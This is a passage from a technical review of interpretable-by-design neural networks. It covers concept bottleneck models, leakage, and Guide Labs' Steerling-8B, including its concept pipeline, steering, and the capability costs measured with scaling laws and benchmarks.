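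According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings but tends to give worse predictions. In the original experiments, the training method made little difference to how accurately the networks estimated the concepts. The joint model got 3.1% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3.4% for the other two, but did slightly worse on the X-ray concepts. All three had lower errors than linear probes on an ordinary network. The results also depend heavily on λ, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges. It used Koh and colleagues' values of 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

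The design lets a person correct a wrong concept estimate by hand. Suppose the second part computes the arthritis grade as 0.5 times the severity of bone spurs plus 0.8 times the narrowing of the joint. If the first part estimates 2 for the spurs and 1 for the narrowing, the grade is 1.8. A radiologist who sees that the narrowing is 2 can overwrite the estimate, and the grade becomes 2.6 without retraining.

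Correcting a concept by hand is safest if the second part was trained on correct values. After joint training, the second part may depend on patterns in the first part's outputs, such as a value of 0.7 for a concept that is clearly present. A 1 entered by hand would then be unlike the values it was trained on. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) tested several ways of intervening on independent and joint models and found qualitatively similar results, so the problem isn't always serious.

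### Concepts and labels from language models

Hand-labeling concepts is expensive, and most text datasets have no such labels. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) obtain the concepts and labels automatically. They ask ChatGPT for concepts that go with each class, such as "predictable plot" for bad film reviews. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, then scores how close each training text is to each concept. GPT-4 doesn't have to label every text, and they could use the method on datasets with more than 500,000 texts.

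The similarity scores are noisy, so the method includes a step called Automatic Concept Correction, which sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that this narrowed the performance gap with ordinary models. But the step uses the correct answers to alter the concept scores. A favorable review that complains about a predictable plot gets a zero for that concept, so the unit learns something closer to "predictable plot, in a bad review".

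Classifiers trained with this method were competitive with ordinary ones and sometimes better. Generating text is harder, because a few named concepts can't determine the next word. The text-generating version therefore also has unnamed units, which could carry the same information as the named ones. To prevent this, training includes an adversary that predicts the concepts from the unnamed units, and rewards the network when the adversary fails.

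With the adversary, turning up a named concept steered the text successfully in 76 to 95% of cases across four datasets, according to the team's results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Without it, the rate was 21 to 69%, even though accuracy at recognizing the concepts changed by less than half a percentage point. So a unit can detect its concept almost perfectly while the network relies on other units to write about it. The steerable model's text was less fluent than that of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 on three of the four datasets. In the worst case, its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model.

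### From documents to 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues wanted to use named concepts throughout the training of a general-purpose language model, Steerling-8B. No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so they built a system called Atlas to make one:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 to 256 tokens, and have the open language model Mistral-Small attach 10 to 15 short tags to each. This gave 14 million different tags.
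2. Group similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters, and discard about 17,000 that Mistral-Small rates as incoherent.
3. Have Mistral-Small name and describe each remaining cluster, then merge near-duplicates. About 33,600 concepts remain.
4. Add about 126 labels from lists that the team drew up for tone, references to demographic groups, and AI alignment.
5. Train a smaller model to recognize all 33,732 labels, and run it on the whole training text, about 11 billion chunks.

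They checked each stage by having Mistral-Small rate from 1 to 5 how relevant the labels were to the text, and counted 2 ("weakly present") as a success. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50. The smaller model's labels, which Steerling learns from, averaged 2.94, just below "moderately present". Mistral-Small had helped to make the list it was rating, but its ratings don't seem inflated, since people who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

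The list of concepts reflects the training text. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, while the alignment list has only about eight labels, so a researcher who wants to monitor something like deception may find no named concept that fits.

### Whether people recognize the concepts

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift:

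lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

For example, a word has a lift of 100 if it makes up 1 in 100 words in chunks with the concept but only 1 in 10,000 overall. Nine people saw only these words, wrote a name for them and rated whether they formed a recognizable concept. They rated the words as recognizable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

Eight people then rated how well different names fit the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

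| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Raters chose the Atlas name over a human one in 62% of comparisons, even though the people had written their names from the same words the raters saw and Mistral-Small had written the Atlas names from the tags.

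The study supports the naming method, but it covers only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the list. It also compares names with words in the training text and doesn't involve Steerling. A unit trained with the label "academic publishing" could still learn to respond to something else.

### A sum that is always exact

Steerling's 32 transformer layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h, for each position in the text. An ordinary language model computes a score for every possible token y by multiplying h by that token's output weights, W_y. Steerling first divides h into three parts:

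h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the contribution of the named concepts. Each has a direction, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits in the same way:

score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

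Suppose "academic publishing" has an activation of 0.8, and its direction multiplied by the output weights for "Wiley" gives 3. The concept then adds 2.4 to the score of "Wiley". If the other concepts add 4.1 and the residual ε adds 0.5, the total is 7.0. Switching the concept off lowers the score to 4.6, as long as ε is kept fixed, because recomputing it would restore what the user removed.

This exactness comes from the arithmetic, as it does when researchers add back an SAE's error term, so an untrained network would have it too. In normal use the output layer receives all of h, so Steerling's layer is not a bottleneck in the original sense. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no residual, in which everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual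 because removing it sharply reduced the capability of a smaller test model.

### Training the model to use its concepts

The sum is informative only if the named units match their names and the residual is small. Training adds three losses to the usual prediction loss to encourage both.

The concept loss compares the named units with the Atlas labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not where, so the model combines its activations for the chunk's masked tokens, k₁ to kₙ, into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept:

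1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

One token with an activation of 0.9 brings this to at least 0.9. But 75 tokens at 0.03 also bring it to about 0.9, so a unit can satisfy the loss without singling out any word. The loss also treats a concept as absent whenever the labeling model missed it.

Madsen and colleagues report an average concept loss of 0.002, but this is almost no evidence that the units work, because the average covers 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In a test sample, the labeling model gave each chunk about eight labels. A model that assigned every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0022.

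Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more useful figure: an area under the curve (AUC) of 96.2% for detecting named concepts. This is the chance that a case where a concept is present gets a higher score than one where it is absent. The units have clearly learned something about their labels. Still, if 3.8% of the absent concepts outrank a correct one in a given chunk, that is more than 1,200 concepts.

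The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correct named concepts leave out. It adjusts only the unnamed units, not the layers that produce h, so the unnamed concepts are in effect a post-hoc dictionary fitted while the network is still training. Dropout more directly discourages the network from relying on the residual. It randomly removes some of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so a network that relies on the residual makes worse predictions.

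The independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating the named ones, much like the adversary in Sun and colleagues' models. But it penalizes only linear correlations, so other kinds of overlap can remain. The measured overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during mid-training, a shorter second stage of training, but rose to 2.86 when the team fine-tuned the model to follow instructions.

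Training also gradually replaces correct concept values with the model's own estimates. The output layer receives values based on the labels all the time at first, half the time later, and never by the end of mid-training. This schedule moves from Koh and colleagues' independent training to their joint training. It is meant to limit leakage while preparing the model for use, when no labels are available.

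In a smaller model, this schedule strongly affected whether the concepts' directions matched their names. Mistral-Small rated how well the tokens that each direction promotes most fit the concept's name, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating stayed near 2.6 when the use of correct values fell to zero early, but reached about 3.7 when that use stopped falling at one half. The finished Steerling-8B scored 3.81, where 4 means that the tokens mostly fit. These ratings are better evidence for the names than the concept loss is, but they test what a unit adds to the output, not which texts activate it, and the two can differ, as with the "John" neuron.

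### Masked training and the effect of removing a word

Steerling also has to show which words in the prompt mattered. It learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and training masks anywhere from very few to nearly all of the tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

Because masks are common in Steerling's training, masking a word is a fair test of its importance, as it was for the models with masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues kept masking words in the user's messages when they trained Steerling to follow instructions, so that prompts with masked words would still resemble its training data.

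However, they score the words with integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from the mask's internal representation to the word's and adds up the output's response at each step. Only the ends of this path are familiar to the model, though they describe the whole path that way. A point halfway between the mask and "Paris" doesn't correspond to any token. This hardly matters if the method moves one word at a time, because the steps add up to the effect of masking that word. If it moves all the words together, as the standard version does, how the total is divided among the words depends on these unfamiliar mixtures. Comparing the scores with the effects of masking each word would show how much this matters.

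Steerling can also retrieve training text that resembles its output. Madsen and colleagues state that this resemblance does not show that the retrieved text caused the output.

### How much of the prediction runs through concepts

On the coverage measure described earlier, concepts of either kind contributed 85.1% of the prediction after pretraining, 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after instruction tuning. The residual contributed the rest.

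The 89.3% figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it is not the share that a reader could follow by name. The measure also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers the score. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. The concepts then get 90% of the credit, although their net effect is 1, the same as the residual's.

Three-quarters of Steerling's concepts are unnamed, and people or language models have to interpret them after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 unnamed concepts. It also criticizes post-hoc methods on the grounds that one can decompose a model's activations in infinitely many ways. The same criticism applies to the unnamed concepts, since no labels determine which ones the model should learn.

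To save memory, the team also compresses the concepts' 101,196 directions, which confines them to a 256-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional space. In a smaller model, this compression reduced the concepts' share of the prediction from about 90% to 80%, and the residual supplied the rest.

Guide Labs also reports in its announcement that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is a better test than adding up contributions, because it shows what the model can do without the residual. Removing the unnamed concepts in the same way would reveal more.

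### Steering through the concepts

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that post-hoc methods can't guarantee that the effects of two changes will add up when the changes are made together. The effects do add up in Steerling's final sum. But to make the model write about a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's direction to h in many of the earlier layers. That change then passes through nonlinear steps, so the exact sum no longer predicts the result.

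They tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral-Small rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality, and they combined the averages with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
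| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never activated, no matter how strongly the researchers added the corresponding directions. They concluded that the model couldn't respond properly to a change that wasn't in its training. So they included steering in mid-training, with one loss that increases the activation of the chosen concept's unit and another that raises the probability of the concept's high-lift words. In a controlled comparison, this raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving the quality of the text.

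Building a direction into the model did not make that direction a reliable way to control it. Even after mid-training, steering only matched the combined score that a simple prompt had achieved on the earlier model, and mid-training may have improved prompting too. Steering did express the concepts more strongly, which could be useful when a prompt isn't enough.

Suppressing a concept needs another adjustment. Subtracting its direction lowers the scores of related tokens but raises those of tokens pointing the opposite way. For example, suppressing a concept for publishing promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers now subtract only from the scores of tokens that the concept favors. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates suppression on a prompt that otherwise leads the model to give instructions for making explosives. This example shows that suppression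 can work, but not how often it fails or how easily a user could get around it. The benchmark measures neither, because it tests only whether steering can make a concept appear.

### The unexplained layers and the lack of outside tests

The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers and contains only about 4% of the model's parameters. If Steerling answers "Austin" to the question about the state containing Dallas, the sum might show that a concept for Texan cities contributed to the answer. It wouldn't show whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorized the answer. Ismail and colleagues can trace a concept's activation back to words in the prompt, which shows where the information came from but not what the layers did with it. Finding those steps would still require the circuit methods described earlier.

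All of these measurements of Steerling come from Guide Labs, the company that built it, and there seem to be no independent ones. Guide Labs calls itself a "product-focused research company", and in June 2026 it introduced Clarity, a product that gives users access to the model. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes an outside user's attempt to run Steerling on a small Nvidia computer, but running a model doesn't test its explanations.

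Guide Labs has released the base model's weights, so other researchers could make such measurements. They could set the unnamed concepts and the residual to zero and see how much ability remains. They could also shuffle the concept names and rate the favored tokens again to get a baseline for the score of 3.81.

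## What fitting the network to an explanation costs in capability

A readable model has to compete with ordinary models that cost the same to train and run. Researchers report how far readable models fall short in benchmark points, nats of loss or multiples of compute, and a gap that looks small in one unit can be large in another.

### Converting lost performance into compute

A fair comparison trains both models on the same data with the same compute, and tunes both equally carefully. If the readable model does worse, the next step is to work out how much more compute it would need to catch up. Researchers do this with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its training compute C:

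L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−b

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. Suppose b is 0.05 and the readable model's reducible loss is always 2% higher. It matches the ordinary model when its compute C′ satisfies

1.02 · A·C′^−0.05 = A·C^−0.05

which gives C′/C = 1.02^20, or about 1.5. So a 2% higher reducible loss costs half as much compute again. The answer depends heavily on b:

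| Rise in reducible loss | Compute needed if b = 0.05 | Compute needed if b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 1.07 times |
| 2% | 1.5 times | 1.14 times |
| 5% | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 1.9 times |

The GPT-4 result described earlier is a price of this kind, since inserting the SAE cost a factor of ten in compute.

A constant percentage gives a constant multiplier at every scale. The multiplier grows with scale if the readable model also improves more slowly. For example, if its b were 0.045 instead of 0.05, then each time the ordinary model got 100 times more compute, the readable model would need 167 times more to keep up. A single small experiment can't distinguish these cases, so anyone who hopes to train a leading model this way needs measurements at several scales.

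### The argument that readability can be free

In the worked example at the start, two different functions fitted the training data perfectly, and choosing the additive one cost nothing. Some researchers think this situation is common. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the collection of models whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best:

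all M with L(M) ≤ L(best) + ε

If this set contains a readable model, using it lowers performance by at most ε. Madsen and colleagues report that Semenova, Rudin and co-authors showed in 2022 that such sets are large in practice and contain models with very different structures.

If one model in a million is readable, about 100 of 100 million equally good models would be readable, as long as readability is unrelated to accuracy. That assumption is the weak point of the argument, because even a huge set of equally good models can contain no readable ones.

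The argument is well supported for tabular data, such as Rudin's examples of criminal records and the electrical grid. These datasets have few columns, and the outcome often depends on things that nobody recorded, so many kinds of model, including simple ones, reach the same maximum accuracy.

Language models haven't reached a comparable ceiling. Their loss keeps falling as compute grows, so a restriction that wastes some of a model's capacity will tend to raise its loss. Even a small tolerance gives up a lot here, as the 2% example shows. Training also might not find a readable model even if one existed. But the improved version of InceptionV1 became both more accurate and more readable, so the two goals don't always conflict.

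Madsen and colleagues use the Rashomon effect, in which many different models reach nearly the same accuracy, mainly as an objection to post-hoc explanations. These explanations describe whichever of those models training happened to produce, and two such models can even disagree about whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. Fixing the list of concepts before training removes some of this arbitrariness, but it can do so without losing accuracy only if some of the equally accurate models make their predictions from those concepts.

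### Gemma with and without the sparse autoencoder

Chen and colleagues measured what adapting Gemma models to an SAE does to their general abilities. One of their tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Gemma 2 model | Original | Adapted, SAE removed | Original with SAE | Adapted with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 49.3 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
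| 9 billion | 70.0 | 68.8 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| 27 billion | 72.1 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

The first two columns differ by at most about a point, and Chen and colleagues conclude that adaptation doesn't harm general ability. That is a fair reading of those columns, which have standard errors of about 0.4 points. But the adapted model's later layers receive only SAE features when the SAE is in place, so anyone who wants that property has to accept the scores in the last column, which are 3.5, 4.3 and 0.8 points lower than the original models' scores.

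The small drop for the largest model isn't part of a consistent trend with size. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the drops were 2.9, 1.6 and 2.6 points. On MMLU, adaptation recovered only a quarter to a third of the performance lost by inserting the SAE.

These scores are for one SAE in one layer. Capability falls further as the explanation covers more layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss after adaptation was 2.45 nats with three SAEs and 2.78 with seven, which means the typical probability of the correct token was 28% lower with seven.

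Adapting the network takes little training time. Ordinary SAE training followed by adaptation took 12 hours to bring the loss of Gemma-2-2B with an SAE down to 2.57 nats, compared with 243 hours for end-to-end SAE training. On Llama-3.2-1B, adaptation was again faster at first, but end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss than adaptation did. Which method is better can therefore depend on how low the loss needs to be.

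### Why weight-sparse models are expensive

At the other extreme, the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. At b = 0.05, that much extra compute would make up for a reducible loss 26 to 41% higher. The models need the extra compute both during training and for every token they process in use.

Graphics processors run networks with mostly zero weights inefficiently because they are built for dense matrices. They load numbers in large rectangular blocks and multiply whole blocks at once. If 999 out of 1,000 weights are zero and the rest are scattered, the processor spends nearly all its time multiplying by zero. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, which could skip the zeros.

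Doing a thousandth of the multiplications at a sixteenth of the speed would still be about 60 times faster in principle, but in practice, fetching scattered weights from memory is slow. Another problem is that a weight at zero may need to become nonzero again later in training, so the researchers calculate updates and the optimizer stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros.

Gao and colleagues think their models could be improved, for example by training them better to make use of the many neurons that now never activate. Some chips can also skip zero weights if every group of four contains at least two, but this at most doubles the speed. But Gao and colleagues expect a gap to remain even on specially designed chips, because routing each weight separately takes space that a dense design can use for arithmetic.

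Hardware is only part of the reason sparse models are less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero ones made predictions worse, and a faster chip would not change that. But sparse and dense models did well and badly on the same tokens about as consistently as two dense models that started from different random values. This suggests that sparse models don't have unusual gaps in their abilities, at least on the Python code the researchers used.

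### Guide Labs' scaling experiments

Madsen and colleagues make the most ambitious claim about lost capability. They report that adding concepts imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases, across three orders of magnitude of compute.

They trained four families of models. Two were autoregressive, which predict one token after another, and two were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens, like Steerling. Only one family of each type had the concept layer. All used the same data, optimizer and general training schedule. For each family, the team chose four compute budgets, trained four to six model sizes at each, estimated the lowest loss possible at that budget, and fitted scaling laws to the results.

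This is the right kind of experiment, but it covers a narrower range of compute than the claim implies. The budgets span a factor of 17 for models without concepts and 31 for models with them. Steerling extends the range for concept models to nearly four orders of magnitude, but it used 760 times as much compute as the largest budget for models without concepts, so there is no model without concepts to compare it with at that scale.

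The fitted numbers are also hard to interpret as a cost:

| Family | Exponent of loss on compute | Fitted loss with unlimited compute (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 |

Taken literally, the estimates mean that the concept models improve faster and eventually overtake the ordinary ones by about 0.7 nats. There is no obvious reason for this, since the output layer normally receives the same list of numbers in both kinds of model. The 90% confidence intervals for the last column are wide and overlap within each pair.

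Madsen and colleagues have a more plausible explanation for the steeper slopes. Every model had the same list of concepts, and the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model. This handicap shrinks as models grow, so their loss falls unusually fast. That seems right, but it means the slopes mostly reflect the shrinking handicap, so we can't tell from them how much capability is still lost once it has gone.

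The concept layer's share of the parameters falls to about 4% in Steerling, and would be under 1% in a leading model with the same number of concepts. But Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept currently needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one to add its contribution. A million named concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the rest of Steerling, unless the team compressed them as it did the unnamed ones.

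Based on the small concept models, Steerling's predicted loss was 2.61 nats, and its actual loss was 2.72. Madsen and colleagues count this as a successful prediction, and it is much closer than the 2.25 that a simpler formula gave. But the actual loss is still 4% higher than predicted, and even at the steepest slope in their results, closing that gap would take about 1.8 times the compute. The gap doesn't measure how much adding concepts hurts performance, because the prediction also came from models with concepts. It could be due to Steerling's data and masking schedule, which differed from those of the small models.

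They also found that their four measures of interpretability improved with scale. Training on more text mainly improved the match between concepts' directions and their names, while making the model larger mainly improved how well it detected concepts and kept named and unnamed ones separate. So no single split of compute between model size and data is best for every measure.

Steerling's overlap between named and unnamed concepts was 1.55, which is lower, and so better, than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone. But it was worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that considered model size and data separately and fitted the small models better. We can't safely conclude from these results that a much larger model would have cleaner concepts.

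### Steerling compared with other models

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling with six open models of similar size, which by their count used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. They describe Steerling as within about 10% of the average. The last column here leaves out the two mathematics tests:

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
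| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling scores 11% below the six other models' average of 57.8. It beats the two weakest but scores 14 to 23% below each of the other four. Its lead over those two comes entirely from mathematics, which the team added to the second stage of training. That stage raised its score on one set of school maths problems from 14 to 44. After instruction tuning, Steerling averages 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, 26% below the average of 45.4 for five similar models.

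Only the approximate number of parameters and the benchmarks were the same for all these models. The other models' scores mostly come from their developers, who may have used different test procedures. OLMo 2 scores 79.8 on one science test where the others score between 46 and 53, which probably reflects a difference in procedure as well as ability.

Differences in training both hurt and help Steerling in the comparison. It had less compute, which lowers its scores for reasons unrelated to concepts. During the first stage of training, an overly aggressive masking schedule lowered its MMLU score by about a quarter from its best, though the second stage more than made up for this. But Steerling is newer than most of the other models, and its developers could choose the dataset that gave the best results among public ones of its size. Better data can make up for a lot of compute. Their formula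 for training compute also leaves out the compute used to label 11 billion chunks of text with concepts.

Neither the peer comparison nor the scaling experiments include a matched control, an 8-billion-parameter model with the same data, masking and compute but no concepts. Training one would take a lot of compute, since Steerling's first training stage alone took 320 processors about three weeks. A matched pair of one-billion-parameter models, scored on benchmarks as well as loss, would take far less and would still be better evidence than the peer comparison.

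The team ran one well-matched benchmark comparison, which tested the training that teaches Steerling to respond to steering. Two runs used the same starting point and main data mixture, but only one included the steering phases. Their averages on five benchmarks were 51.9 with steering training and 52.0 without it. Steering training therefore seems to barely reduce benchmark performance, but the comparison doesn't show the effect of the concept layer, which both models already had.

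### Why the costs differ so much

The methods restrict very different amounts of a network's computation, and most leave some way around the restriction:

| Method | What it restricts | What it leaves free | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Neurons in a layer compete | Weak activations, which LayerNorm can restore | Like an ordinary model within 5% of its size |
| Sparse attention | Information passes between few pairs of tokens | Processing within each token | A permitted rise of 0.02 to 0.04 nats |
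| Gemma adapted to an SAE | One layer passes on only SAE features | All other layers | 0.8 to 4.3 points on MMLU |
| Steerling | The final scores divide into concepts | All 32 earlier layers, and the residual | 11% below peers that had more compute |
| ParityTransformer | Each MLP reads only a few active features | Attention | An estimated 8 to 14 times the training compute |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Nearly all weights are zero | A table of which token tends to follow which | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

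The rows use different models, data and units, so their order is only a rough guide. Better evidence comes from testing one method with and without the component that lets the network bypass its restriction. SoLU models did much worse without the extra LayerNorm, as did Guide Labs' test model without its residual. Both had kept much of their capability through computation that the explanation didn't cover. A method may therefore lose little capability because it explains less, so the loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the computation the method makes readable.

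Some restrictions also reduce capability only slightly because they remove things the network hardly used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that many attention patterns may be redundant, since models perform nearly as well after training has removed most of them. Networks seem to lose much more capability when nearly all their weights have to be zero.

How much capability a network loses also depends on where its training starts. The adapted Gemma models and the models with sparse attention kept most of what they had learned in ordinary training and needed only a short period of adjustment. The weight-sparse models had to learn everything while the number of usable weights shrank. Designs further from standard practice are also at a disadvantage because nobody has spent years optimizing them. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, for example, replace the single number on each connection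 with a learned curve that a person can plot and sometimes turn into a formula. They take more compute to train than standard networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has convincingly shown them working at the scale of large language models.

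## Whether the training makes the explanation true or only makes it look true

Conformity training rewards a network for scoring well on some measure of fit, so a good score afterwards is no surprise. It can mean any of three things:

- The network now computes its answers as the explanation describes.
- The network satisfies the measure, but the real work happens somewhere the explanation doesn't look.
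- The named units do produce the answers, but their names carry no information, so "red wing" is no better a label than "unit 17".

A network can have high accuracy and a close fit in all three cases, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart.

### When a match produced by training is still evidence

An explanation can be true of a network because the network was trained to match it, so a good fit isn't worthless as evidence just because training aimed at it. A building matches its plans because the builders followed them, and a plumber can still use the plans to find the pipes. Madsen and colleagues defend trained explanations on similar grounds, arguing that training can make the prediction depend on the explanation's units.

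Whether training made the explanation true is an empirical question, and a good result is evidence that it did only if a bad one was possible. Interchange intervention training largely failed on the hardest navigation tests, so its success with BERT counts as evidence. The exactness of Steerling's sum is not evidence of successful training, because the arithmetic guarantees it before any training.

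The explanation should also predict the effects of interventions not used in training. Suppose a layer has ten yes/no concepts, which gives 1,024 possible settings, and training intervened on 100 of them. If the explanation then predicts the network's answers for the other 924, the best account is that the network uses the concepts as described, because memorizing 100 responses would not explain its answers to the rest. This supports the explanation only for the kinds of changes tested. After training, Geiger and colleagues' two-unit network passed every test but still mixed its inputs slightly.

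### How an accurate concept score can hide an answer

Leakage is the best-studied way for a network to satisfy the measure while relying on something else. Suppose a layer has two units for nearly the same concept, such as "has a red wing" and "has red on its wing". Let c be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and let g be some other fact about the image, also 1 or 0, that no unit names. The network computes

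s1 = 0.1 + 0.7c + 0.1g

s2 = 0.1 + 0.7c

| c | g | s1 | s2 | Both rounded at 0.5 | 10 · (s1 − s2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Both scores are right every time when rounded at 0.5, so the layer's measured concept accuracy would be 100%. But ten times the difference between the scores equals g, so if the task is to predict g, the next layer can get every answer right, while someone who knew only whether the wing was red would have to guess.

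The concept loss doesn't penalize this. If the four cases are equally common, s1 and s2 have the same average squared error, 0.025, and the same average log loss. But training on the task rewards the network for including g.

Correcting the concepts by hand destroys the hidden signal. If a user sets both scores to 1, their difference becomes 0, and the network computes its output as if g were 0, regardless of its actual value. If the user changes only s1 from 0.8 to 1, the next layer calculates a g of 2, a value that never occurred in training. Rounding the scores before passing them on removes the leak, because both units then encode only c.

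*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a more natural version. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts can't separate them. But a network can learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the next layer can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

The problem arises because a concept loss rewards a unit for containing the concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a distinction from information theory between sufficient representations, which keep all the information about a concept, and minimal ones, which keep only that information. Both scores in the example are sufficient, but only s2 is minimal.

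### Leakage in trained concept bottlenecks

If a concept layer limits what reaches the prediction, removing most of the concepts should increase the prediction's error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested this on the knee X-rays by training networks with a single concept each and comparing them with an "oracle" that predicts the arthritis grade from that concept's true value. Across the ten concepts, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained networks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so they must have been using information beyond the concept. Their error with all ten concepts was 0.42, barely better than with one. Networks whose two parts were trained separately had errors much closer to the oracle's.

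Training the concept units before they have any contact with the task isn't enough to fix this, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to recognize two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no". A second network then had to decide from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. It got 69% right, when it should have got 50%.

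Training had not rewarded the first network for encoding whether a digit was odd. But a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The scores therefore preserved part of the images' arrangement. The direction along which the images varied most was enough alone to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the "is a 4" score correlated strongly with position along that direction.

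Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had concept labels for only two of them. Those two labels settle the answer only when they agree, which is half the time, so the best possible accuracy from the labels alone is 75%. The jointly trained network got over 90%, and each of its two named units also predicted the sign of the missing number, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

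Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a third, unnamed unit to absorb this extra information. This reduced the leak only slightly, to an AUC of about 0.69, and the new unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept. They also tested a method that makes the units uncorrelated, but uncorrelated units can still share information. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have no correlation, even though x determines x².

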